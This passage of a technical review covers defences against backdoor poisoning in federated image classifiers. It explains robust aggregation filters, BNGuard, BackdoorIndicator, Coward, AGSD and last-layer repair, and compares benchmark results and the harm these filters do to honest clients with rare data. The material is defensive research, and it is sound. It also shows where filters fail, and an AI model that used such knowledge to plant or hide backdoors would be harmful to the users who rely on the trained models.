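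A federation of a few institutions could instead train several models, leaving out a different member each time. If one of five hospitals is malicious, only the model trained without that hospital will be clean, and its answers to OOD inputs should differ from those of the other four. Leaving out an honest hospital with unusual patients might produce the same effect, and the extra training would take a lot of compute.

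### A test for the global model

The following procedure uses only the global model, so it works with secure aggregation.

1. Collect at least 1,000 images of each of several OOD kinds, including near ones and ones that the system will meet in use. Don't show them to the clients. With 1,000 images, a class share of 10% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, which is small enough to detect most changes that matter.
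2. Train several clean reference models with different random seeds, because honest runs differ, and follow the federation's procedure as closely as possible.
3. For each model and each kind of image, record the histogram of labels and the average confidence. Add some genuine main-task images and compute AUROC and FPR95.
4. Compute $D$ for the global model, and for each reference model against the average of the others. Flag the global model if its $D$ is higher than all of theirs. With 14 comparable references, an honest model would exceed them all about one time in 15. Testing five kinds of image could raise the chance of a false alarm to one in three.
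5. Separately, flag a large rise in confidence or FPR95, or a large fall in AUROC, even if the histogram looks normal.
6. Repeat the test over several rounds, because attack success can fluctuate from one round to the next.
7. If the model is flagged, find the class with the largest excess and test again with new images of the same kind. If the excess remains, hold back the release and look for an honest explanation, such as a client whose data consist mostly of that class.

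## Can the server find the poisoned updates by inspecting them?

Testing the global model can reveal a backdoor only after the server has averaged in the poisoned updates. A server that receives each client's update separately could look for poisoning earlier. It can check whether an update is unusually large or differs from the others, though it can't see that the client trained on house numbers.

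Defences at this stage either limit how much any one update can change the average or try to find and discard the malicious updates.

### Limiting updates and discarding suspects

In the earlier example, four honest clients upload changes of +0.02, +0.04, +0.06 and +0.08 to one parameter, and a malicious client uploads −0.40. With equal weights, the malicious client moves the average from 0.05 to −0.04.

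Norm clipping limits the length of each update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the length exceeds a limit $S$, the server shrinks the whole update:

$$\Delta_k \;\to\; \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right).$$

In a round with $K$ equally weighted clients, no client can then contribute more than $S/K$ to the average. If the limit in the example is 0.10, the malicious value of −0.40 becomes −0.10 and the average rises to 0.02.

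The geometric median replaces the average with the point $z$ that has the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$z^{*} = \arg\min_z \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert z - \Delta_k \rVert.$$

For a single parameter, this is the ordinary median, which is 0.04 here and would stay 0.04 even if the malicious client uploaded −400. The RFA defence uses a weighted version of this rule.

Multi-Krum adds up each update's distances to the others and keeps the updates with the lowest totals. In the example, the malicious update has a total of 1.80, while the honest totals are between 0.52 and 0.60. Discarding it restores the honest average of 0.05. Krum is stricter and keeps only the update with the lowest total.

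FLAME filters by direction. It compares clients in pairs using cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\langle u, v \rangle}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths, and 0 when they are at right angles. FLAME keeps the largest group of similar clients, discards the rest, clips what remains and adds some random noise.

All four rules depend on malicious updates having some recognisable property. Clipping helps if the attacker needs large updates, but an attacker who takes part in many rounds may not need them, because small changes add up. The geometric median resists a minority of extreme updates better than a minority that are all shifted moderately in the same direction. Multi-Krum and FLAME rely on honest updates being more similar to one another than to malicious ones.

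In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, the best rule depended strongly on the attack. In their patch-backdoor test on CIFAR-10, clipping completely stopped the one-round attack with scaled-up updates, but Krum let it succeed 76% of the time. The scaled updates were far from the honest ones but close to one another, so Krum failed to reject them. When the malicious clients instead poisoned their data over 300 rounds without scaling their updates, Krum cut attack success to 5%, while clipping left it at 49%.

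The table gives their results for the slower edge-case attack, with 10% of clients malicious. Dao and colleagues report the two filters only on CIFAR-10.

| What the server does | Malicious updates caught (%) | Attack success, CIFAR-10 (%) | Attack success, handwritten characters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | – | 46.6 | 91.6 |
| Norm clipping | – | 46.8 | 93.8 |
| RFA | – | 54.0 | 96.5 |
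| Multi-Krum | 83.5 | 35.4 | – |
| FLAME | 7.0 | 58.0 | – |

Multi-Krum did best, but the test gave it an advantage because the server was given the number of malicious updates in each round. It still let through about one malicious update in six, which was enough for the attack to succeed on a third of its inputs. FLAME seems to have made the attack more effective. Less than 3% of the updates it discarded were malicious, so it mostly removed benign updates that would have diluted the attack.

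### When honest clients disagree

With non-IID data, the outlier may be an honest client's update. Suppose the honest clients in the example upload −0.20, +0.05, +0.10 and +0.30, and the malicious client uploads +0.08. Multi-Krum now discards −0.20 and keeps the malicious update, which is near the middle.

*Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this problem defeats filters, using nine published filters, five image datasets and one set of loan records. In the standard setup, the server picked 25 of 100 clients per round, and 30% of the clients were malicious. The attackers split a patch trigger into pieces, and each malicious client trained on one piece. A defence counted as successful if it brought attack success below 20% and lowered accuracy by at most three points.

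Three of the better filters, FLAME, FreqFed and FLDetector, worked for most ways of dividing the data between clients. All three failed at a Dirichlet parameter of α = 0.1, where the mix of classes differs greatly from client to client. Attack success was 92% with FLAME, 93% with FreqFed and 96% with FLDetector. In tests on CIFAR-10 that varied α in small steps, FLAME stopped working below about 0.4.

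Differences in the mix of classes weakened the filters most. A model trained mostly on ships tends to predict "ship", much as a backdoored model tends to predict the target class. Differences in dataset size also weakened some filters, since a client with few examples trains an unusual model. Adding different amounts of noise to the clients' images had almost no effect.

The filters were worse at detecting poisoned updates on harder tasks. On CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but more varied pictures, they failed in almost every setting. They also failed more often with larger networks.

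Ye, Li and colleagues then tested an extreme case in which each honest client held pictures of only one class and the attackers used edge-case inputs. Each honest client gave all its pictures the same label, and nobody else had the data to check that label. The attackers' mislabelled planes looked no different to the server. Eight of the nine filters failed. The ninth, FoolsGold, succeeded because the attackers' updates were more alike than the honest ones, but Ye, Li and colleagues consider this advantage unreliable.

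They conclude that better filters can bring only small improvements, although they still recommend FLAME, FreqFed and FLShield where clients' data differ mildly. Even that advice may be optimistic. Three studies tested FLAME against patch backdoors on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network, 100 clients and α = 0.5, and got very different results:

- Ye, Li and colleagues counted FLAME as successful, with 30% of clients malicious.
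- Lian and colleagues found that it caught 78% of malicious updates and left attack success at 28%, with 4% of clients malicious.
- Dao and colleagues found that it caught 12% and left attack success at 84%, with 10% of clients malicious.

How the attackers trained may explain part of the gap. Ye, Li and colleagues found that several filters, including FLAME, worked better when attackers poisoned more of their data or trained for longer, because their updates then differed more from honest ones. The attackers in Lian and colleagues' test trained for longer than the honest clients. The values of α at which FLAME works therefore depend on the attack.

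### How BNGuard works

Xu and colleagues designed BNGuard specifically for the OOD backdoor. It ignores almost everything in an update and examines only batch-normalisation running statistics.

Batch normalisation is a common component of image classifiers that keeps the signals inside a network on a steady scale. A layer of the network has many channels, each of which responds to a particular feature, such as a vertical edge. During training, batch normalisation takes a small batch of images, computes the mean $\mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_B^2$ of each channel's values, and rescales the values:

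$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + \epsilon}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Once the model is in use, it may have to classify one image at a time, with no batch to average over. The network therefore stores a running mean and a running variance for each channel during training and uses those instead. After each batch it updates the running mean by

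$$\mu^{r} \leftarrow (1-m)\,\mu^{r} + m\,\mu_B,$$

and the running variance in the same way. With the common setting $m = 0.1$, 22 batches are enough to move the running mean 90% of the way to a new value. A client that starts a round with the server's running statistics will soon replace them with a description of its own images.

BNGuard uses these numbers as follows.

1. The server adds each client's update to the current global model, which gives it the model that the client trained.
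2. It finds the first batch-normalisation layer in each model and reads the running mean and running variance of every channel.
3. It reduces them to four numbers per client: the average and the variance of the running means across channels, and the average and the variance of the running variances.
4. It divides the clients into two clusters using k-means, a method that places two centres so that each client is as close as possible to one of them.
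5. It averages the updates in the larger cluster and discards the others.

For example, suppose the layer has three channels, with running means of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and running variances of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The means have an average of 0.4 and a variance of 0.027, and the variances have an average of 1.0 and a variance of 0.167. The server would represent this client by (0.4, 0.027, 1.0, 0.167). In ResNet-18, the network that Xu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the first such layer has 64 channels, so this step reduces 128 numbers to four.

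### Why the first layer reveals unfamiliar images

Consider a channel whose values average 0.5 on road signs and 0.1 on some kind of OOD image, with a variance of 0.04 on each. A client that trains only on road signs ends up with a running mean of about 0.5 and a running variance of about 0.04. If a fifth of another client's images are OOD, its running mean will be about

$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.42,$$

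and its running variance about

$$0.04 + 0.8 \times 0.2 \times (0.5 - 0.1)^2 = 0.066.$$

The mean falls by 16%, and the variance rises by 64% because a mixture of two kinds of image is more spread out than either kind alone.

SoDa, the refined OOD attack, disguises a malicious model's parameters, but the model still computes its running statistics from training images that include the OOD images.

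The first layer is closest to the original pixels, so it reacts directly to differences in brightness, colour and texture. Xu and colleagues argue that later layers can hide these differences as they transform the signal. They tested this by running BNGuard with statistics from other layers. The table gives the malicious acceptance rate and, in the last column, the honest rejection rate averaged over the three tasks, both as percentages.

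| Layers used | CIFAR-10, even data | CIFAR-10, uneven data | CIFAR-100, uneven data | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Middle | 41.3 | 49.3 | 64.3 | 33.2 |
| Last | 79.8 | 74.3 | 10.8 | 26.5 |
| All combined | 3.8 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 27.3 |

Combining all the layers worked only when clients had similar data. A plausible reason is that deeper layers respond to whole objects, so their statistics depend on whether a client has more ships or more horses. Earlier layers respond to edges and colours, which vary less between classes. That would also explain how BNGuard avoids the difficulty that Ye, Li and colleagues describe, since an unusual mix of classes barely affects the statistics it examines.

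### What "false positive" means

Xu and colleagues use "false positive rate" to mean the share of malicious updates that a defence accepts, because they call an update positive when the defence judges it to be honest. In most work on detecting attacks, a positive is a suspected attacker, so a false positive is an honest client that the defence wrongly flags.

Dao and colleagues use the second meaning in their benchmark, which includes BackdoorIndicator, a filter that uses OOD images. Their "false positive rate" is the level of false alarms in rounds without malicious clients. Ye, Li and colleagues likewise use "true positive rate" for the share of malicious clients that a defence catches, while Xu and colleagues use it for the share of honest updates that a defence keeps.

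Suppose a round has 16 honest and four malicious clients, and a filter discards two honest updates and three malicious ones. The filter has accepted 1/4 = 25% of the malicious updates and rejected 2/16 = 12.5% of the honest ones. Xu and colleagues call the first figure the "false positive rate", but the term usually means the second. Anyone comparing BNGuard with BackdoorIndicator needs to know which rate each table contains.

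### Results

The main test of BNGuard on uneven data used three values of α. Four of the 20 clients were malicious, and the OOD inputs were handwritten digits. All values except α are percentages.

| α (lower is less even) | CIFAR-10 attack success | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 attack success | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.72 | 72.20 | 0.12 | 58.65 |
| 0.3 | 7.90 | 88.14 | 0.00 | 66.07 |
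| 0.7 | 6.74 | 89.41 | 0.00 | 67.71 |
| Average | 7.79 | 83.25 | 0.04 | 64.14 |

FLAME's average attack success rate in the same test was above 99% on both tasks. BNGuard's averages were 7.79% and 0.04%, about what one would expect without any attack. Xu and colleagues give no clean reference model for these values of α, but BNGuard's averages are close to the rates of the clean models in their other experiments.

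BNGuard's model was also more accurate than FLAME's in every column but one. The exception was CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, where BNGuard's model scored 72.2% and FLAME's 75.9%. BNGuard may have discarded useful honest updates in that setting, but Xu and colleagues don't report what share of honest updates it rejected there.

BNGuard also worked with 100 clients when the server picked 20 of them in each round. It accepted 0.6% of malicious updates when the data were evenly distributed across clients and 3.5% when they were not. It was slightly less consistent with other types of network. Its weakest result was with MobileNetV2, a small network for phones. There it accepted 8.8% of malicious updates on CIFAR-10, and the attack success rate was 13%. BNGuard took 0.3 seconds to inspect a round of updates, the same time as FLAME, while DeepSight, another filter, took six minutes.

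### What BNGuard needs

BNGuard works only on models that contain batch normalisation. Most image classifiers of the kind Xu and colleagues tested do, but language models usually use other forms of normalisation that store no running statistics. BNGuard therefore can't protect federated instruction tuning.

Honest clients must also form a majority of the clients picked in each round. Suppose 45 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks 20 at random. Malicious clients will outnumber honest ones in about 23% of rounds. Even if BNGuard separates the two groups perfectly in such a round, it will keep the malicious updates and discard the honest ones. Every BNGuard result that Xu and colleagues report comes from a federation with 20% malicious clients, so it is unclear how well the method would work if that share were closer to half.

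K-means always returns two clusters here, so the server discards somebody's update in every round, even when nobody is attacking. Xu and colleagues also tried MeanShift, a clustering method that chooses the number of clusters itself. It accepted 0.9% of malicious updates and rejected 1.4% of honest ones, compared with 1.5% and 0.8% for k-means. MeanShift could be the better choice for a federation that is rarely attacked, but there are no results from attack-free rounds for either method.

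Honest clients may differ in ways that these tests leave out. Dirichlet splits vary the mix of classes, but real clients also have different cameras, lighting and scanners, and the first layer of a network is sensitive to these differences. If one hospital's scanner produces darker images, its running statistics could look like those of a client with OOD data. The noise experiments by Ye, Li and colleagues don't show whether BNGuard would confuse the two, because it wasn't among their nine filters.

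Xu and colleagues did not test BNGuard against an attacker who adapts to it, so it may perform worse against one. They tested it only on OOD backdoors, so their figures don't cover edge-case inputs.

BNGuard, Multi-Krum and FLAME all require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. In the first example, the server would receive only the sum of the five changes, −0.20, which could result from one client uploading −0.40 or from all five uploading −0.04. Operators therefore have to choose between secure aggregation, which protects every client's privacy, and these defences against a few malicious clients. Lian and colleagues note that secure aggregation interferes less with defences that examine the combined update or the finished model, but these tend to reduce accuracy or require trusted resources, such as clean data.

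### Running statistics can break other defences

An update normally includes the changes to the running statistics, so a server that filters or clips whole updates processes those changes along with the trained parameters. Lian and colleagues found in 2026 that this had ruined their own CIFAR-10 experiments on distributed backdoors. All 20 runs of ResNet-18 with FLAME stopped after six to eight rounds because the model's outputs were no longer finite.

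A check on another network, VGG-11, suggests a cause. After 14 rounds of clipping and added noise, some of its running variances had become negative. Batch normalisation takes the square root of each variance, so a negative one makes the calculation fail. For example, noise that lowers a stored variance of 0.01 by 0.02 leaves it at -0.01.

Lian and colleagues corrected the problem by excluding running statistics from all defence calculations, then averaging them over the clients that the filter accepted. They reran every CIFAR-10 experiment that used a defence. The correction lowered attack success under Multi-Krum but raised it under FLTrust, which compares each update with one that the server trains on its own clean data. FLTrust accepted about 60% of malicious updates after the correction, up from about 26%.

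Including the running statistics can help or hurt a filter, depending on how it compares updates. Published results for the same defence may differ only because one study included them and another did not. BNGuard avoids the numerical failure because it only reads the statistics and adds no noise to them. Its success also suggests that the statistics contain useful evidence, at least of OOD attacks, so it seems sensible for a server to examine them separately from the parameters rather than discard them.

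### The cost to honest clients with unusual data

A filter that removes outliers also removes honest clients whose data are rare. Wang and colleagues tested this in *Attack of the Tails* by dividing pictures of Southwest planes between the attacker and ten of the 200 clients. Those ten clients were honest and labelled the planes correctly, but the filter, Krum, never accepted an update from them or the attacker.

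Multi-Krum accepted some updates from the clients with Southwest planes, but less often than updates from other clients. Wang and colleagues explain that Multi-Krum rejects only a few updates per round, so it can't reject all the updates from clients with Southwest planes when several of them take part in the same round.

These exclusions also weaken the defence, because the honest clients' correctly labelled planes are the data that would train the model to resist the backdoor. Krum kept the attacker out in this experiment, but if a malicious update had got through, nothing would have corrected it.

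Wang and colleagues' accuracy-parity test, which used the WOW planes, had a similar outcome. Krum kept the attack's success rate low over 50 rounds of poisoning, but it also rejected updates from the one honest client that held those planes, so the model was much less accurate for that client than for the others.

When the data concern people instead of planes, the excluded clients may belong to a minority. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes Touat and colleagues' finding that standard defences can mistake updates from minority groups for attacks. A hospital that treats an unusual population could contribute to every round and still receive a model that works badly for its patients. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) adds that a wrongly flagged client may lose its reputation, payment for taking part and the chance to join later projects. Developers should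 therefore consider whether excluding an honest client would do more harm than missing an attacker.

Later work has tried to reduce this conflict, though mostly for bad data rather than deliberate attacks. *FedPCA* (2025) examines clients with wrong labels. A model makes large errors on their data, but also on rare data with correct labels. Giving more weight to clients with large errors helps those with rare data but also spreads the wrong labels, while giving them less weight does the opposite. If both groups have equally large errors, the server needs other information to tell them apart.

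*FedTilt* (2025) also aims for a model that is fair and robust. In a demonstration with two clients and artificial data, it reached similar accuracy for both clients and tolerated outliers in one of the classes. This is weak evidence about backdoors, because outliers that arise by chance are easier to handle than examples an attacker has chosen.

Ye, Li and colleagues suggest replacing the single shared model with personalised federated learning, in which each client keeps a version adapted to its own data. A client can hold back some of its parameters from the averaging or continue training the global model locally before using it. A hospital with unusual patients would then depend less on whether the server accepts its updates. Ye, Li and colleagues expect local training to make a model gradually forget a backdoor, but forgetting one that affects house numbers may take a long time, because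 the clients' road signs don't contradict what the model has learned about house numbers.

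## Can the server use unfamiliar data of its own to find or repair the damage?

A house-number backdoor can last a long time because no honest client has house numbers in its data. The server can fill that gap by collecting photographs of houses, cats or furniture.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) images are much easier for the server to get than a clean dataset for the main task. A server that coordinates hospitals, for example, may have no scans of its own, but it can use public photo collections, because OOD images only have to be unlike the clients' data. The images also don't need expert labels, because none of the main task's labels apply to them.

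### A backdoor that preserves an earlier one

Li and Dai's *BackdoorIndicator* (2024) uses such images to test for malicious updates. Its premise is that every backdoor input is OOD relative to the genuine examples of the target class. For example, a car that the attacker wants the model to label "bird" belongs to the main task, but it looks nothing like the birds in the training data. This sense of "OOD" is looser than the one that applies to house numbers, and it also covers patches, striped walls and edge-case inputs.

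They then trained a CIFAR-10 classifier centrally and planted two backdoors with the same target class, one after the other. The first used cars in front of a striped wall, and the second used a small pattern of pixels. The first backdoor's success rate soon fell to almost zero if they didn't plant the second, but it survived if they did, even though the training data no longer contained the car images used to plant it.

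Batch normalisation made the effect seem negligible at first, because the network's running statistics had shifted to describe the newer images and no longer suited the cars. The effect became clear once the researchers restored the statistics from just before the second backdoor.

Li and Dai suggest that both backdoors teach the model to send unfamiliar inputs to the same class, so training on one refreshes the other. Ordinary training only reinforces the link between genuine birds and "bird", and the link between unfamiliar inputs and that class fades. They have no theoretical account of this and caution that it may not hold for every pair of backdoors.

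### Planting an indicator

BackdoorIndicator uses this effect by planting a harmless backdoor in the global model before each round. The planted backdoor should partly survive malicious training but not honest training.

1. The server collects a few hundred images whose true classes do not occur in the main task, and gives each one a random label from the main task. One photograph of a cat might become "stop" and another "yield".
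2. It stores the global model's running statistics, then trains the model briefly on these images. A penalty keeps the parameters close to their old values.
3. It stores the new running statistics, puts the old ones back and sends the model to the clients.
4. When the clients return their updates, the server rebuilds each client's model, inserts the statistics that it stored in step 3 and runs the model on the planted images.
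5. For each label $j$, it computes $a_j$, the share of images with that planted label that the client's model still assigns to $j$. It rejects the update if

$$\max_j a_j \ge \varepsilon.$$

Because the server takes the maximum, it doesn't need to know the target class. If a malicious client is teaching the model to predict "speed limit", the images that happened to get that label should keep it while the others lose theirs. The label with the highest share is also the likely target.

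The threshold $\varepsilon$ was 95% for CIFAR-10 and EMNIST character recognition. For CIFAR-100 it was 85%, because planted labels fade faster when there are more classes.

Swapping the statistics protects the main task as well as the test. When the server planted handwritten characters in a CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 73% with the new statistics and 87% with the old ones restored.

### How many malicious updates it caught

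In the main experiment, ten of 100 clients took part in each round, and one of the ten was malicious. The CIFAR-10 data were very uneven (α = 0.2), and the server planted 800 images from CIFAR-100. The attacker used one of four training methods, three of them refined, and started early, midway or late in training. The table shows average percentages over the 12 resulting runs for each kind of trigger.

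| Trigger | Malicious updates caught | Honest updates rejected | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, BackdoorIndicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel pattern | 85 | 23 | 67 | 15 |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 70 | 26 | 77 | 20 |
| Striped wall behind a car | 71 | 24 | 57 | 8 |
| Edge-case inputs | 64 | 24 | 53 | 18 |

The FLAME filter caught at most about 5% of malicious updates in any of these runs. It also threw out about 44% of honest ones, and the edge-case attack's average success rate rose to 72%.

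BackdoorIndicator was weakest on edge-case inputs, which are the closest of the four to a whole OOD input. In the worst edge-case run, it caught only 28% of malicious updates. Timing had a strong effect that the averages don't show, with catch rates often lower when the attack began early. The weakness on edge-case inputs didn't carry over to CIFAR-100, where BackdoorIndicator caught 77% to 100% of edge-case updates and held attack success to about 10% or less.

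With BackdoorIndicator, the server judges each update separately, so the method doesn't need most clients to be honest. When 60% of the clients in each round were malicious, it still caught 94% of the updates from a plain pixel-pattern attack. BNGuard would fail in such a round because it keeps the larger of two clusters of updates.

An attacker who knows about the test can try to erase the indicator. Against one such attacker, the catch rate fell to 53% and attack success rose to 39%. Also limiting the size of updates raised the catch rate to 75% and lowered attack success to 10%.

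Wan, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *MARS*, found a more serious weakness when they compared BackdoorIndicator with their own defence. BackdoorIndicator caught at least 90% of updates from a simple attack, but fewer than half from one refined attack and none from another, called 3DFed. Li and Dai had reported that it caught 98% of 3DFed updates. The two groups split the data differently, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap, and nobody has resolved the discrepancy.

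### Why honest clients can look guilty

BackdoorIndicator rejected about a quarter of honest updates in the main experiment. Li and colleagues, who proposed a rival test called Coward, attribute this to OOD prediction bias, the tendency of unattacked classifiers to assign unfamiliar images to a few classes.

Suppose the server plants 800 images, 80 for each of ten labels. Suppose also that an honest client's model has retained none of the planted labels but classifies 96% of unfamiliar images as "truck". It will then classify about 77 of the 80 images with the planted label "truck" as trucks, giving $a_{\text{truck}} = 96\%$. The server rejects this honest update because $a_{\text{truck}}$ is high whether a model retains the planted labels or classifies nearly every unfamiliar image as a truck.

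Planting random labels also seems to make the bias worse. Li and colleagues followed one client and found that, with planting, the class its model was biased towards changed often from round to round instead of staying the same. They suspect the random labels are responsible, because the model has to learn different answers for images that look alike.

### A watermark that should survive

Coward reverses the test, using Li and colleagues' observation that two backdoors with different target classes interfere with each other. When they planted one backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier and then a second with another target, the first backdoor's success rate fell much further than it did under ordinary training alone. Apparently, both backdoors map the same unfamiliar inputs to their own target classes, so the newer mapping replaces the older one.

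The server can therefore plant a mark that honest training should leave mostly intact and malicious training should destroy.

1. The server takes about 1,000 OOD images and assigns each of their classes to one class of the main task. Every handwritten 0 might become an "airplane" and every 1 an "automobile". This assignment never changes, which avoids the disorder that random labels create.
2. It warps a fifth of the images slightly and labels all the warped ones "ship". This response to warping is the watermark.
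3. It trains the global model briefly on both sets and swaps the running statistics in the same way as BackdoorIndicator.
4. After local training, it measures the share of warped images that each client's model still labels "ship". It rejects the update if the share is 5% or less.

In a simulation where all ten clients took part in every round, one client behaved honestly for 20 rounds and then began its attack. The share for its model dropped to almost zero, while the shares for the other nine models stayed high.

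An honest model that calls most unfamiliar images "truck" will usually pass, because it has learned to associate "ship" with the warping rather than the picture underneath. It fails only if its bias toward "truck" overrides the watermark almost completely. This can happen when a client's data is very lopsided, and the rejection rate for honest models rose to 14% when Li and colleagues raised the threshold to 20%.

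### Coward and BackdoorIndicator compared

Li and colleagues tested both methods, with the same OOD images, against one client that planted a small visible pattern. All values except α are percentages.

| Main task | α (lower is less even) | Malicious caught, BackdoorIndicator | Malicious caught, Coward | Honest rejected, BackdoorIndicator | Honest rejected, Coward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 97.5 | 99.0 | 23.0 | 3.9 |
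| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 93.0 | 99.0 | 31.0 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.9 | 95.0 | 98.0 | 47.0 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 76.0 | 98.0 | 43.6 | 8.6 |
| EMNIST | 0.9 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 57.8 | 1.6 |
| EMNIST | 0.3 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 45.6 | 8.3 |

The main difference is how often honest clients' updates are rejected. In a round with nine honest clients, a 31% rejection rate discards 2.8 honest updates on average, and a 9.6% rate discards 0.9.

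The size of Coward's advantage depends on the setup. The server planted handwritten characters for both CIFAR tasks, which doesn't suit BackdoorIndicator on CIFAR-10. When the server planted CIFAR-100 images for the CIFAR-10 task instead, BackdoorIndicator rejected 14% of honest updates and Coward rejected 7%. The two groups' results for BackdoorIndicator also differ when CIFAR-100 is the main task and the server plants CIFAR-10 images. Li and Dai report that it rejected 16% of honest updates under a pixel-pattern attack, while Li and colleagues measured 45%.

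Coward usually did better than BackdoorIndicator against refined attacks. On CIFAR-10, Neurotoxin, an attack designed to last, succeeded 4% of the time under Coward and 79% under BackdoorIndicator. But Chameleon, another long-lasting attack, succeeded 26% of the time under Coward and 8% under BackdoorIndicator.

These tests don't cover another gap in Coward, which arises when the attacker's target class matches the watermark's class. Coward relies on the watermark disappearing, which happens because the two classes differ. If both are "ship", the preservation effect that Li and Dai found should preserve the watermark, and the malicious client would look honest. Li and colleagues kept the attacker's target fixed and tried only the nine other classes for the watermark, with catch rates of at least 98.5%. With ten classes, a match would happen by chance one time in ten. A server could change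 the watermark's class between rounds so that an attacker would not escape every time.

In one test, an attacker guessed the watermark's class and tried to plant a similar watermark. When the attacker changed the guess every round, the detection rate fell to 62.5%, but attack success reached only 23% because the extra watermark interfered with the attacker's own backdoor.

### Probing clients' models with altered images

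A server can also use OOD images without planting anything. *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning* (Ali, Nepal and colleagues, 2024) describes AGSD, a defense that tests how clients' models respond to images altered by small, calculated changes that push them away from their usual labels. AGSD relies on the tendency of backdoored models to assign these altered images to the attacker's target class, and to do so with unusually high confidence.

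The server divides the updates into two clusters. It then alters about 50 images to mislead the model made by averaging all the updates, and runs every client's model on them. It gives a model a higher trust score if its answers are varied and unconfident. The server keeps the cluster with the higher average score, even if it is the smaller one. It also tracks each client's scores over time and leaves out clients with poor records.

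Choosing clients by trust matters because random selection can give malicious clients a majority. When Ali and colleagues made 45 of the 100 clients malicious and drew ten at random per round, malicious clients outnumbered honest ones in about a quarter of rounds.

AGSD normally uses images from the main task, but a variant uses OOD images. To defend a classifier of German road signs, the server altered CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. Across four attacks, the variant kept attack success at or below 2%, compared with 91% to 100% under plain averaging. Accuracy was between 87% and 90%.

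Both versions worked less well when data was spread unevenly across clients. Ali and colleagues measure unevenness by the share of each class's images that goes to a particular group of clients, so higher values mean less even data. At 0.5, the OOD version's accuracy on road signs fell to 37%. At 0.7, its accuracy was 54% and the attack succeeded 45% of the time. The version with genuine road signs kept 87% accuracy at 0.5 but fell to 9% at 0.7.

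### Repairing a poisoned model

AGSD and the two planting methods need individual updates, so they can't be used with secure aggregation. A repair method needs only the finished model. *Detoxification of Poisoned Recognition Models by Fine-tuning with Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Takano and Nakamura, 2025) retrains the last layer of a poisoned classifier on a few labelled images and many unlabelled out-of-distribution ones.

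The labelled images have their ordinary labels, and in the simplest version each OOD image has a flat label that gives every class the same probability (10% with ten classes). Another version tilts the flat label slightly towards the class of any labelled image that the OOD image resembles. The researchers hoped that flat labels would correct the boundary between two classes where the poison had shifted it.

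They tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained by a federation of five clients, one of them malicious. That client had subtly altered some of its training images, without changing their labels, to make the model confuse two classes. The poisoned model's accuracy was 66.5%. The server had 60 labelled images and 9,940 OOD images from CIFAR-100.

| Images used to retrain the last layer | Accuracy (%) |
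|---|---|
| None (poisoned model) | 66.5 |
| 60 labelled | 76.9 |
| 9,940 OOD, flat labels | 77.9 |
| Both, flat labels | 78.0 |
| Both, tilted labels (best setting) | 78.5 |

The 60 labelled images alone produced most of the gain, and adding the OOD images raised accuracy by another 1.1 to 1.6 points. The OOD images are more useful to a server with no labelled data, since they did just as well on their own. But Takano and Nakamura don't report how accurate the model would have been without poison, so some of the improvement may have come from retraining the last layer and not from undoing the attack. Retraining the whole network on both sets of images raised accuracy by only about one point.

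Accuracy is also the wrong measure for an OOD backdoor, which barely lowers it. Still, flat labels directly contradict what such an attacker teaches. The server could use its own house numbers to train the model to give every sign equal probability when it sees one. But retraining only the last layer might not be enough. If the earlier layers represent house numbers and speed-limit signs in nearly the same way, the last layer can't make the model less sure about house numbers without also making it less sure about real signs.

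### Would any of this stop a house-number attack?

None of these methods has a published test against an attack whose trigger is a whole OOD input. The closest is BackdoorIndicator's test on edge-case inputs. Li and colleagues' closest test used a natural feature of a genuine image, such as a striped wall, as the trigger. With the warped watermark, Coward caught 98% of updates poisoned this way and rejected 12% of honest ones. Ali and colleagues tested only triggers that the attacker adds to images, and Takano and Nakamura didn't test a backdoor. Xu and colleagues used whole OOD inputs as triggers, but none of the defences they tested uses OOD data held by the server.

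There is some reason to expect the planting methods to work. House numbers fit Li and Dai's premise better than any trigger Li and Dai tried, because house numbers are OOD relative to every class, not just the target. Li and colleagues also saw a backdoor spread to images that the attacker had never used. A malicious client had trained on animals and vehicles with a small added pattern, and its model assigned most handwritten characters to the attacker's target class, even though the server had planted nothing. The effect might be even stronger in a client that trains on actual OOD images.

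But SoDa, the refined OOD attack, keeps malicious models close to honest ones, much like the attacks that defeated BackdoorIndicator in tests by Wan and colleagues. BNGuard detects SoDa through the running statistics, which the planting methods replace before they test a client's model. A server could run BNGuard first and a planting test afterwards, since they rely on different evidence.

Planting could also make the global model more confident about OOD inputs, because it repeatedly trains the model to give definite labels to unfamiliar images, which is the opposite of what flat labels do. Li and colleagues found that clients' models spread their answers more evenly with Coward than in plain federated training, but they didn't measure whether the released model was more confident about OOD inputs. A server could stop planting shortly before release and check the model's confidence on such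 inputs.

### Must the server's images resemble the attacker's?

The server apparently cannot use unfamiliar data of its own to find or repair the damage from triggers that the attacker adds to genuine images. Li and Dai tried four sources of planted images on CIFAR-10 against a plain attack.

| Planted images | Malicious updates caught (%) | Honest updates rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 95.6 | 22.4 |
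| Assorted photographs | 95.8 | 19.0 |
| Handwritten characters | 93.0 | 32.3 |
| Random noise | 90.0 | 41.3 |

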